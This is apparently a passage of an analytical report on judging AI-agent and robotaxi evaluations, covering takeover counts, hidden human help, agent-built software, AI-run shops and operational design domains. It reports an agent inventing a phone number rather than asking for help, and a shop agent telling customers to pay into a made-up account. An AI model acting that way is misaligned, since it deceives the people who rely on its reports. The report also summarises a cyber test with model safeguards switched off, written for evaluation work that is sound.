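The remote operator's error explains only part of Waymo's trouble with school buses. Waymo had recalled its vehicles in December 2025 after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The recall was for software that could lead a car to pass a bus after first slowing or stopping. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a query into whether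 the fix had worked. Reuters reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated them all. The safety researcher Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the NTSB's final report may take 12 to 24 months, so the account of the January pass could still change.

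### Why counts of takeovers mislead

Before robotaxis ran without drivers, the usual public measure of their progress was the *disengagement*. California required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report each year how many miles they drove and how often the car left autonomous mode because the technology failed or safety required the test driver to take over. News stories often ranked companies by miles per disengagement. In 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing these reports with others that focus on failures of the driving system.

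The number of miles per takeover depends heavily on where a company drives. Suppose a car needs one takeover per 30,000 miles on easy roads and one per 1,000 miles on difficult ones. If it drives 90,000 easy miles and 10,000 difficult ones, it will have 13 takeovers, or one every 7,700 miles. If the company splits the same total evenly to learn more about difficult roads, the car will have about 52, or one every 1,900 miles, so its published takeover rate will be four times as high even though the car is no worse.

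The number of takeovers also depends on the safety driver. A cautious driver takes over earlier than a relaxed one, often when the car would have coped. Companies have to decide which takeovers were necessary for safety, and they may decide differently. A company could improve its number by telling drivers to wait longer, but this would make its tests more dangerous. The count also leaves out remote advice, so a car that stops and waits for a remote agent could have a better record than one whose safety driver briefly takes the wheel in the same spot.

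Takeovers are still useful evidence of individual weaknesses. Engineers can replay a takeover in simulation to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not intervened, then classify it by severity. A company can also track its own takeover rate over time if the routes and instructions to drivers stay the same. But the raw count is not a good basis for comparing companies or for estimating how a car will perform without a driver.

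Total mileage has a similar weakness when a company doesn't say whether a safety driver was in the car. Nuro reports in its letter more than 1.7 million autonomous miles on public roads with no at-fault incidents, but it doesn't separate miles with a safety driver from miles without one. Safety drivers deserve part of the credit for the clean record on any miles they supervised.

### Hidden help and the crash record

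Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy, and that the public can't judge those claims without knowing how often the cars get help. The companies reply that the car keeps control throughout and stops safely if nobody answers its request. They also prefer to judge a service by its results, since the people a car might hit care more about whether it crashes than about whether good decisions came from the software or a person.

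Each side has a point, because autonomy and safety are separate properties. A service could depend on people every few miles and still be very safe, as long as those people are available, so an evaluator should also check their availability. Zoox says in its letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. Waymo says that software improvements have materially reduced requests per mile, but it hasn't published the figures. If it kept its February ratio of agents to cars, a fleet of 30,000 cars would need about 700 agents on duty at any time.

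The crash record is the companies' best evidence. Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that over its first 127 million fully autonomous miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, counting only crashes that caused serious injury or worse. The human rate is an estimate for those areas, which matters because a national average would include rural highways where Waymo's taxis don't go. The result also reflects any remote assistance the cars received, so it applies to the whole service.

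A reduction of this size would be hard to explain by chance or by small errors in the estimate for human drivers. But Waymo made the comparison itself, and the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so an attentive, sober driver would be a harder standard to beat. Outsiders can check some of the evidence because Waymo doesn't redact the descriptions in the crash reports it sends to NHTSA.

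The record is also too short to show how often Waymo's cars kill people. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year and about 40,000 people die on the roads, or roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, 127 million miles would produce one or two deaths, too few for a meaningful comparison. The crash count also leaves out violations that don't end in a collision, such as illegally passing a loading school bus, which is one reason regulators investigate those passes separately.

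Tesla has much less driverless experience than Waymo. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* contrasts Tesla's first million unsupervised miles with Waymo's 200-million-mile lead. In February, Waymo's fleet was covering a million miles in less than two days. A million miles can reveal common problems, but serious crashes are so rare that even a perfect record over that distance would be weak evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers.

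## What supported demonstrations of AI agents have shown

Many demonstrations of AI agents are easier to check in one respect than robotaxi rollouts, because they leave behind something outsiders can inspect, such as a program, an app or a shop's accounts. In several well-known cases from 2025 and 2026, the developers also described the help their agents had, so readers can compare what people first saw with what they found out later.

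### Two large programs built by agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes an Anthropic project in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, which translates C source code into instructions that a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three processor families. It also passed 99% of the tests in most standard suites, including a notoriously demanding one from GCC, an established free compiler.

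The agents had no internet access, and nobody steered them step by step. Carlini put most of the effort into their environment, collecting test suites, writing checks, and adding new tests when the agents made mistakes. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug in the Linux build, Carlini wrote a harness that compiled most of the kernel with GCC and only the remaining files with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault lay outside those remaining files, and if it failed, the agent could narrow the search by compiling more of them with GCC. This let each agent look for a different bug.

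This help limits what a buyer can infer about the agents' next project. A team writing a compiler for a new language, for example, would have no GCC to compare results with and no ready-made test suite. The help doesn't count against the finished compiler, because users can run it without the tests used to build it.

The compiler also needed GCC for some steps. Starting Linux on ordinary PC processors requires a piece of code no larger than 32 kilobytes, and the compiler's version was more than 60, so it called GCC for that step. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were buggy enough that Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration video.

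Even with all its optimizations on, the compiler produced slower code than GCC with none. Carlini tried hard to fix several such limitations, but new features and repairs frequently broke functions that had worked before. Kapoor and colleagues put the ceiling at around 100,000 lines of code. They also cite the project's first public bug report, titled "Hello world does not compile", after the program that beginners traditionally write first. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compiler tools, was nonetheless generally impressed. Carlini had set out to find what models could just barely do, and the result supports a claim of that kind, but not replacing GCC with the new compiler.

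In January 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used hundreds of agents to build a web browser. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents worked for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Much of the work went into the harness that coordinated the agents. When all agents had equal status, they avoided difficult tasks, and twenty of them got only as much done as two or three. Lin had more success with planners that created tasks, workers that carried them out, and a judge that decided whether to continue.

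In the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin said that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, and that people could stop a run but not redirect it once it had started. A count of interventions would therefore be zero, even though the agents had plenty of other support. They could consult the official web standards, compare screenshots of their pages with reference images, and rely on a strict programming language to catch many errors.

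Two days after Cursor announced the browser, a developer writing as embedding-shapes reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) that none of the last 100 versions of the code would compile cleanly. Cursor had published screenshots but hadn't identified a version that outsiders could run to reproduce them, so for several days the public had no good way to check its claim. A week later, Lin showed Willison the browser loading GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN. It was slow but usable. JavaScript, which most modern sites depend on, didn't work because one of the agents had switched it off. The two accounts are compatible, since the agents were changing the code constantly and Lin let them introduce small errors to keep the work moving.

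Lin says that Cursor never intended the browser for production, and an inspection of the code suggests it would have been a poor basis for a product. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gives the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of systems the firm sees. Changes would take about four times as long as in a codebase that scores 4. The firm sells the tool that produced this score, so it has a reason to emphasize bad code, but its finding fits Carlini's experience that repairs broke other things.

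Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that the developer embedding-shapes then built a rival browser by steering a single agent for three days. The browser had 20,000 lines of code and could display web pages. The two browsers differed in scope, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but it is still a reason not to judge a demonstration by its number of agents or lines of code.

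The cost of Cursor's browser is also unclear. Lin writes of "trillions of tokens", while Kapoor and colleagues list about 3 billion, at $10,000 to $50,000. Lin's figure may include other experiments, but the two figures differ by a factor of several hundred, so a buyer cannot tell whether the method is affordable.

### Shops that kept their human helpers

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over a messaging app. Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge and posed as the agent's wholesaler. The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that the agent passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15, for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and sold metal cubes for less than they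 cost. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent but attributed many of the mistakes to a lack of scaffolding.

In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the agent got newer models, a customer-tracking system, a display of what each item had cost, and a web browser. Its prompts also made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which was among the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Because Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions together, the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. The agent's customers, who were employees, had also begun to tire of pressing it for discounts.

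People still did much of the work, including delivering goods, stacking shelves and approving every purchase. They also stepped in when the shopkeeping agent made bad decisions. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such deals. It also tried to recruit a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Anthropic had added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline, but the second agent approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It ran on the same model as the first and had many of the same weaknesses.

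Determined customers could still exploit the improved agent. Kapoor and colleagues note that journalists at the Wall Street Journal got it to give away all its products. In its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs had already called its agents "clearly not ready" to manage businesses by themselves and written that none had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened.

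Retellings of a demonstration can also leave out the human help. In June 2026, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, described the premise of the original experiment as an agent running a business "entirely on its own, with no human input", although Anthropic's own account had named the people who restocked it.

Andon Labs later opened full-size businesses. In San Francisco, it gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop with a three-year lease. Five months later, $60,000 was left, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which summarizes an SFGate reporter's visit. Revenue was far below the cost of the agent's tokens, and people still had to approve its decisions. One clerk said it was almost like running the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist.

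In August, news outlets reported that Luna had fired a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended the dismissal, and people reviewed it and carried it out, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had also forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. A café in Stockholm run by another agent has done no better than the shop. On most days it makes fewer than ten sales, and on many of those days the agent's tokens cost at least as much as the café takes in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

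These businesses kept their human helpers and still lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a later Andon Labs test in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, because it spent little; it sold nothing. Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, and the rules banned unsolicited sales messages, so the test doesn't show whether these models could run a business for a year. But no trial so far has shown an agent running a profitable business without human help.

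### What a successful outcome can hide

Kapoor and colleagues had an agent publish an app in Apple's App Store, which is a clearer goal than running a shop, and the agent succeeded. But the app has faults that Apple's reviewers let through. Its sound switch does nothing, and the screenshot on its store page contains formatting errors.

The invented phone number was a more serious problem, and it appeared only in the agent's logs. The agent had asked for help with its lost credentials, so it could have asked here too. The researchers suspect they may have encouraged this by telling the agent they would judge it on how much avoidable help it needed. If so, their attempt to measure autonomy made the agent less honest. Evaluators who count requests for help should therefore also look for places where the agent should have asked but didn't.

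The logs also recorded a drop in cost. The agent checked Apple's review queue every five minutes, which at first cost about $35 an hour. Without being told to, it handed the checks to smaller helper agents and shortened its memory files, which cut the cost to $3 an hour. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400. The $1,000 total is a poor guide to the price of a second app, because the eight person-hours of setup wouldn't recur and less frequent checks would reduce the rest.

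Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the run provides no evidence about how the agent would handle a rejection. A company that publishes apps would want to know this, since some of its submissions will eventually be rejected. Rejections would matter less to a spammer, who could submit thousands of apps and spread the setup cost over all of them.

### A simulated network with nobody defending it

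In December 2026, AISI had to interpret a success that came with more help than it had planned. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, the institute reported that both OpenAI models, without human help, had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network was hardened, and its designers had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

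AISI stated the conditions alongside the result. It had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models more access at the start than the designers intended. Each condition affects the conclusion differently:

| Condition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Whether an ordinary user could get the released model to do this |
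| No active defenders | Whether a security team would notice and stop the attack |
| Extra starting access | Whether the models could have got that far from the intended starting point |

The first two conditions are reasonable for judging danger, because an attacker may find a way around safeguards and many organizations have nobody watching their networks at night. The extra access is harder to interpret because it was an accident. Real attackers sometimes begin with stolen access, but the institute would need to repeat the test from the intended starting point to find out how much the error mattered. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded on this network, which suggests the task was hard even with the extra access, provided that Sol had it too.

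The result is strong evidence of a dangerous capability, and AISI says it supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. The test doesn't show whether a company's own defended network would withstand such an attack. But companies shouldn't take much comfort from the test's conditions, because at $168 a run an attacker can afford to fail many times.

### Results that a computer can check

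Heavy support matters least when anyone can fully check the result. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours (*Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). If all of them ran throughout, they used about 100 years of agent time (10,000 × 88 hours).

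This much support doesn't make the proof less valid, because a computer has checked every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem they care about, but they don't need to know how many agents failed or who helped them. In a readiness test, a single success with this much support would be almost no evidence that the system is ready.

The value of running many agents on one problem depends heavily on the checker. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a correct proof. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63% (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), and a perfect checker will identify any correct proof. If the checker also accepts 1% of wrong proofs, it will accept about 100 wrong proofs for each correct one, which makes the same agents nearly useless.

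Even a correct proof doesn't show how much it cost to produce or how independently the agents worked. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The answer would affect how much credit the agents deserve for the idea, and how well they might be expected to do on a problem where nobody has found a promising approach.

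### Paid freelance projects

Most paid work produces a result that someone can inspect, but assessing it takes judgment. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested agents on real freelance projects that professionals had completed for pay. Each agent worked from a written brief and the project's files, and human evaluators then decided whether its result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

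This is rapid progress in 13 months. Newer models have overtaken the ones that built the compiler and the browser, so the faults in those projects may not be current limits. The index is also closer to ordinary use than a single showpiece because it covers many projects and counts the failures. But the agent still gets some support, because the brief and files are ready before it starts, whereas a freelancer may have to work out what a client wants. The results also depend on the effort setting, so a customer who pays for less computing may get a lower success rate.

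A success rate of 41.3% can be useful to a client who can recognize bad work. The client can try the agent first and hire a freelancer only if the result isn't good enough. If the freelancer charges *F*, and running the agent and reviewing its result costs *C*, the expected cost is *C* + 0.587*F*, which is less than *F* whenever *C* is below 0.413*F*. For a $500 project, the agent saves money if the run and review together cost less than about $206. At the 2025 success rate of 2.5%, the limit would have been $12.50, which would hardly pay for the review.

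The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every poor result and that there is time to start again. A client who can't judge the work, such as a small business buying its first architectural drawings, couldn't tell which results are in the 41.3%.

### When a supported success carries over

The cases differ in how people can check a result and in what help they still need once they have it:

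| Result | How people can check it | Help still needed in use |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes proof | Proof checker, experts reading the formal statement | None |
| C compiler | Test suites, trial use | GCC for some steps, programmers for repairs |
| Browser | Loading pages, reading the code | Programmers for repairs and missing features |
| Published app | Trial use, reading the agent's logs | None for this app, a person for Apple's dialogs on the next |
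| Shop | Accounts, after weeks or months | Staff to restock, approve and step in |

Support matters less when the customer wants a finished object than when the agent has to keep working. The compiler's users don't need Carlini's harness, whereas a shop needs its helpers every day. Software falls between these cases because someone will have to change it later. A customer who expects the agents to make those changes is buying a service as well as a program, and should ask to see them make several changes in a row without breaking anything.

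A success also carries over better if the user can check the work the same way the developer did. Carlini's agents did well partly because they could use GCC to find their mistakes. A bank translating an old program into a new language can similarly run both versions and compare their outputs, but it would have no such reference for an entirely new program.

Customers change their behavior to exploit an agent's weaknesses, as the journalists showed with the vending agent, while a compiler's test suite does not. Good results with cooperative users are therefore weak evidence of how an agent will perform in a service where people gain by misleading it.

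The agent in the invented claims example is at a disadvantage in all these respects. The insurer would be buying a continuing service, and some claimants would have an incentive to deceive it. Mistakes would also be hard to find afterward, because customers probably won't complain about overpayments, though they may about underpayments. However, a simple program can confirm that the agent added up the receipts correctly and stayed within the policy's limit, so the vendor's results on those steps should carry over better than its results on judging whether a claim was genuine.

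## Stating the claim and the operating conditions it covers

Before testing an AI system, an evaluator should write down the claim a good result would support and the conditions in which that claim would hold. An evaluator who waits for the results may be tempted to choose a claim that fits them.

### Naming the claim

The three kinds of claim in OpenAI's playbook need different tests. For claims about what a system can do under strong elicitation, OpenAI recommends the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably have. A controlled comparison instead keeps the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and uses either one shared harness or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. METR's estimates of task length are comparisons of this kind. When METR expanded its set of tasks and moved to different evaluation software, it retested models under the new setup.

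Testing a claim about safeguards requires attacks as strong as the ones the safeguards are supposed to stop. An evaluator who tries only simple prompts learns little about whether the safeguards would stop an expert. Testing with a far larger budget than any real attacker has may exaggerate the danger.

Readiness is a fourth kind of claim. It requires testing the customer's configuration, with the same model version, scaffold and spending limits, and the same people doing the same jobs. The strongest setup may include support available only in the test, and a harness chosen for fair comparison may be one no customer will run. OpenAI comes closest to a readiness test when it asks evaluators to run at least a baseline through its coding agent, Codex, because users are likely to rely on the same interface. But that baseline doesn't include a performance target or a description of the customer's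 work.

The insurer in the invented example might be interested in all four:

| Kind of claim | Setup it needs | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation | Strongest credible scaffold, tools and budget | The model can recognize a forged receipt |
| Controlled comparison | Same tasks, scoring and budget, with shared or standard harnesses | Model A settles more cases correctly than model B |
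| Safeguard robustness | Strongest credible attack within a stated budget | A dishonest customer can't persuade the agent to pay for an excluded loss |
| Readiness | The deployed configuration, on the customer's ordinary work | The product settles at least 95% of cases correctly |

A readiness claim usually needs a limit on serious errors as well as a success rate. Suppose the insurer also limits overpayments of more than $500 to one case in 1,000. The vendor's demonstration of 200 cases couldn't establish that the agent meets this limit, even if the agent made no errors. An agent that made such an overpayment in one case in 100, ten times the permitted rate, would still have a 13% chance of getting through 200 cases without one (0.99²⁰⁰).

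### What the evaluator tests and what stays constant

Zhu and colleagues identify two decisions that determine what claims a score can support. The *candidate boundary* separates what is being tested from everything around it. The *condition policy* is the evaluator's choice to keep everything outside that boundary fixed, give each candidate an equivalent version of it, or vary it over a range set in advance.

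Suppose two models score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same harness, the difference is evidence about the models, at least in that harness. If each ran in an agent built specially for it, the scores reflect the complete systems, and the model in the higher-scoring system may be the weaker one.

The boundary also determines what counts as a robustness test, which checks whether a result holds when outside conditions change. Rewording the prompt can test a model's robustness, because the prompt is outside the model. If the candidate is a finished product with its own prompt, rewording that prompt creates a different product, so it doesn't test the robustness of the original.

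Any difference that is neither part of the candidate nor a planned variation makes a comparison unreliable. For example, if an insurer compares two vendors' agents and one vendor tidies the documents first, the insurer can't tell whether the agent or the tidying caused the gap in results. The insurer could give both agents the same untidied files, or it could let the vendor keep its tidying software if that software ships with the product.

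A readiness claim should treat everything that will be deployed as part of the system, including people in permanent roles. A vendor that replaces the model after the test has therefore changed the system and needs new evidence. Conditions outside the system should vary during the test as they will in use. Keeping them fixed allows a fair comparison of two products but shows how each performs in only one setting.

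### How automated driving describes operating conditions

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a vocabulary of driving automation from the standards body SAE International. Its examples of operating conditions include geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) criticizes this definition for leaving terms such as "operating condition" vague.

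More detailed standards followed. In 2020, BSI published PAS 1883, a specification for classifying operating conditions, which informed ISO 34503. BSI (2025) then turned PAS 1883 into a guide to applying that international standard, with more examples and a fuller account of the grammar. The scope of the guide, *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, includes describing how wind and rainfall vary over space and time.

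An ODD consists of statements about *attributes*, such as road type or speed, each with a permitted value or range. Shakeri gives the example of a car that may drive only on motorways, with no pedestrians present, at up to 60 km/h. The car is inside its ODD only while all three statements are true:

(road type = motorway) ∧ (pedestrians = none) ∧ (speed ≤ 60 km/h)

An operational design domain (ODD) can list excluded conditions as well as permitted ones. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample ODD for automated trucks that permits motorways and slip roads but excludes heavy snowfall.

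An ODD also needs a rule for attributes it doesn't mention. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, every value of an unmentioned attribute is allowed, so a developer who never thought about smoke has implicitly claimed that the car can drive through it. The opposite rule, that anything unlisted is forbidden, is safer but hard to apply, since almost every journey has some feature that nobody listed. A workable compromise is to list the attributes known to matter, state which of them are unrestricted, and treat any newly discovered attribute as outside the ODD until someone has tested it.

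### Leaving the domain

Shakeri distinguishes the ODD from two related ideas. The *operational domain* is all the surroundings that vehicles drive in, and the ODD is the part of it that a particular vehicle is designed to handle. The *current operational domain* is what the vehicle's sensors measure at a given moment. Monitoring the ODD means checking these measurements against the permitted ranges, so it can fail if the vehicle has no sensor for an attribute that matters.

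Loba and colleagues argue that vehicles on open roads will inevitably leave their ODDs at times, because engineers can't specify everything in advance. When a vehicle leaves its ODD, it has to reach a *minimal risk condition*, for example by stopping in a safe place. To do this, it must measure the relevant attributes correctly, recognize that one is out of range, and carry out the maneuver. For the trucks, Loba and colleagues suggest tracking how often the sensors miss snowfall and how often a maneuver ends in the minimal risk condition. If the sensors miss snowfall too often, the company could improve them or restrict the ODD further.

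### Conditions met and how often they occur

The conditions a system was designed for, called its operational design domain (ODD), may differ from those that occurred in testing. A company might design a car for rain and then test it through a dry summer. Rain would be in the ODD, but the tests would provide no evidence of how the car handles it. An evaluator therefore needs a record of the conditions in each run as well as the ODD.

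The frequency of each condition matters too, because performance can vary a great deal inside an ODD. If *fᵢ* is the share of cases in condition *i*, and *rᵢ* is the system's success rate in that condition, its overall success rate is

*R* = Σ *fᵢ* · *rᵢ*

Suppose the claims agent settles 98% of cases with digital documents correctly and 88% of cases with photographs, and its ODD includes both. In an ordinary week, when photographs make up 20% of cases, it will get 96% right and meet the insurer's 95% target. After a storm, when photographs make up 70%, it will get 91% right and miss the target while still within its ODD. The insurer should therefore write down the mix of cases it expects and retest or recalculate if the mix changes.

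How often a condition occurs also affects how the evaluator should choose test cases. A condition that occurs in 1% of cases will appear only about twice in a random sample of 200. An evaluator who cares about that condition should add more such cases, report their success rate separately, and give them their real weight of 1% in the overall success rate.

### Adapting the ODD to other AI systems

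In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the operational design domain (ODD) from driving to AI in general. Khlaaf's version has five categories: the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm can arise or spread, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and assets such as data and money. A developer works through them to identify risks in a particular use.

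The categories help identify who might be harmed, which an ODD for a car might overlook. They also require a developer to specify what a "human in the loop" is for. The person might correct errors, take responsibility for decisions, or merely be what the typology Khlaaf adopts calls a "warm body". But many of the entries, such as source code and religion, aren't conditions with limits that a running system could check, so the proposal works better as a guide to risk assessment than as a specification of when a system should stop.

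Hollek, Zargham and Kumar's *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) separates the conditions of use, called the *operating environment*, from the behavior expected in them, called the *operational envelope*. Its hypothetical example is a chatbot that answers the public's questions during a measles outbreak. The operating environment, which resembles an ODD, includes the general public as users and excludes clinical diagnosis. One requirement in the envelope is that the chatbot must not increase transmission. Experts divide this requirement into criteria that they can check in a single answer, such as whether the chatbot asks about vaccination when it doesn't know the user's status.

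Another criterion is that the chatbot must decline questions about other diseases, so the evaluator also tests the boundary. Hollek and colleagues then measure coverage as

*C* = (total weight of the criteria tested) ÷ (total weight of all applicable criteria)

Coverage is reported separately from performance. Suppose a chatbot is evaluated on a vaccination criterion with a weight of 3 and two other criteria with a weight of 1 each. If the evaluator tests only the two minor criteria and the chatbot passes both, its pass rate is 100%, but coverage is 40% of the total weight. A single combined score would hide that nobody had tested the most important criterion.

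A third approach treats human help as part of what the customer will deploy. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a *deployment profile*, which reports a system's reliability, the human review it needs, its cost, and the assumptions behind these figures. They tested 16 agent systems from several developers on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. The agent states its confidence in each answer, and a person reviews the answers below a chosen threshold. The reliability of the agent and reviewer together is

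*R* = *c* · *a* + (1 − *c*) · *h*

Here *c* is the share of cases the agent handles alone, *a* is its success rate on those, and *h* is the success rate on the cases sent to reviewers. If an agent handles 70% of cases alone and gets 80% of them right, and reviewers get 90% of the rest right, the combined reliability is 83%.

Two of the systems had almost the same accuracy when working alone, 72.8% for GPT-5.4 and 72.5% for Sonnet 5. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its answers, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, or 96 fewer reviews per 1,000 cases. The difference depends on how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Introducing READY*, by Xue, Chatrath and Zhu, found that this ability was almost unrelated to accuracy across the 16 systems.

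The profile is a readiness claim as defined here because it specifies the human support and sets a target. Chatrath and colleagues choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it on another, and the system qualifies only if the lower end of the statistical range is above the target. However, they assume that reviewers are right 90% of the time instead of measuring their accuracy. The profile also depends on how well the test cases represent the customer's work, so someone still has to describe that work. An ODD can provide the description.

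### An ODD for the claims agent

In the invented example, the insurer and the vendor agree on the following ODD. "Case" means an insurance claim.

| Condition | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD | Exit signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Individuals with a household contents policy | Businesses, anyone acting for a customer | Policy record, sender's identity |
| Language | English and Spanish | Any document in another language | Language detector |
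| Document quality | Up to 30 pages with legible amounts, dates and sellers | Missing pages, or any of those details illegible | Page count, legibility check |
| Tools and permissions | Reading the case and policy, paying the bank account on file | Changing a policy or bank account, using the internet | Blocked request in the access log |
| Money | Up to $2,000 per case and $300,000 a day | Anything above either limit | Payment software |
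| Hostile inputs | Exaggerated losses, altered receipts, text in a document that tries to give the agent instructions | Cases flagged as likely fraud | Separate fraud screening |
| Load | Up to 400 cases per working day | More than 400 | Case counter |
| Human availability | Staff who can take 80 cases per working day | More than 160 cases waiting | Staff roster, queue length |

If a case leaves the ODD, the agent pays nothing, saves its notes and passes the case to the staff, who must respond within two working days. This is the agent's minimal risk condition. Some risk remains, since a customer whose home has flooded may need money quickly, so the ODD needs a time limit. When the load or the queue is too large, passing more cases to the same staff won't help, and the insurer would have to bring in people from another department or tell customers to expect a delay.

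The ODD has to include hostile inputs, except for the cases that the fraud screening catches. A truck can avoid heavy snow that its sensors detect, but dishonest customers try to make their cases look ordinary. If the vendor excluded all fraud, the agent would still receive fraudulent cases, and the exclusion would only give the vendor an excuse for mishandling them.

A case has to meet every condition, so many more cases may fall outside the ODD than fail any single condition. Five of the conditions apply to individual cases: users, language, document quality, money and fraud flags. Suppose 95% of cases meet each one, independently of the others. Then 77% will meet all five (0.95⁵), and about 90 of 400 cases a day will go to staff, who can handle 80. The queue will grow by about ten cases a day and pass its limit of 160 after 16 working days. If the same cases tend to fail several conditions,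 fewer will go to staff, down to 20 a day if the failures overlap completely.

Errors in the legibility check add to the problem. If 20 cases a day have illegible details and the check misses one in ten, the agent will process two cases a day outside its ODD, or about 500 in a year of 250 working days. If the check also wrongly rejects 5% of the other 380 cases, staff will receive 19 unnecessary cases a day as well as the 18 illegible ones it catches. If the vendor makes the check stricter, it will miss fewer illegible cases but reject more legible ones, and making it more lenient will do the opposite.

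The vendor demonstrated the system on hand-prepared documents, which cover only a small part of this operational design domain. The domain also includes creased receipts and dim photographs, as long as they are legible.

### Whether a general-purpose model can have a domain

A critic might object that this approach can't work for a general-purpose model because nobody could list all the relevant conditions. The same model can write code, summarize a contract and give medical advice, and users can type anything. Khlaaf partly agrees, arguing that the number of possible applications has made it intractable to evaluate the risks of general models as a whole.

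Khlaaf responds that developers should assess each intended use separately. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and they have no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle. Similarly, an insurer doesn't need to know everything the model behind its claims agent could do. The agent can only read cases and make payments, and the payment software enforces the limits regardless of what the model writes. Even if every decision were wrong, the agent couldn't overpay by more than $300,000 a day.

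This is a good answer for a product with a defined task and narrow permissions, but permissions limit the damage an agent can do more than they limit the inputs it receives. Two cases may have the same language, length and amount, yet differ in one sentence that confuses the agent. The agent can therefore fail inside the ODD, so the evaluator still has to search for hazards there. The same is true of driving, since no list of attributes captures everything that might happen on a motorway.

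Specifying an operational design domain (ODD) works less well for a general assistant that can visit any website and run any program. Its developer could describe and test a few uses, such as booking travel, and claim readiness only for those. That claim would be honest but much narrower than customers expect. An ODD also can't show that a model is incapable of serious harm, because people who want to misuse the model will ignore the developer's intended conditions.

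### Checking that declared conditions hold

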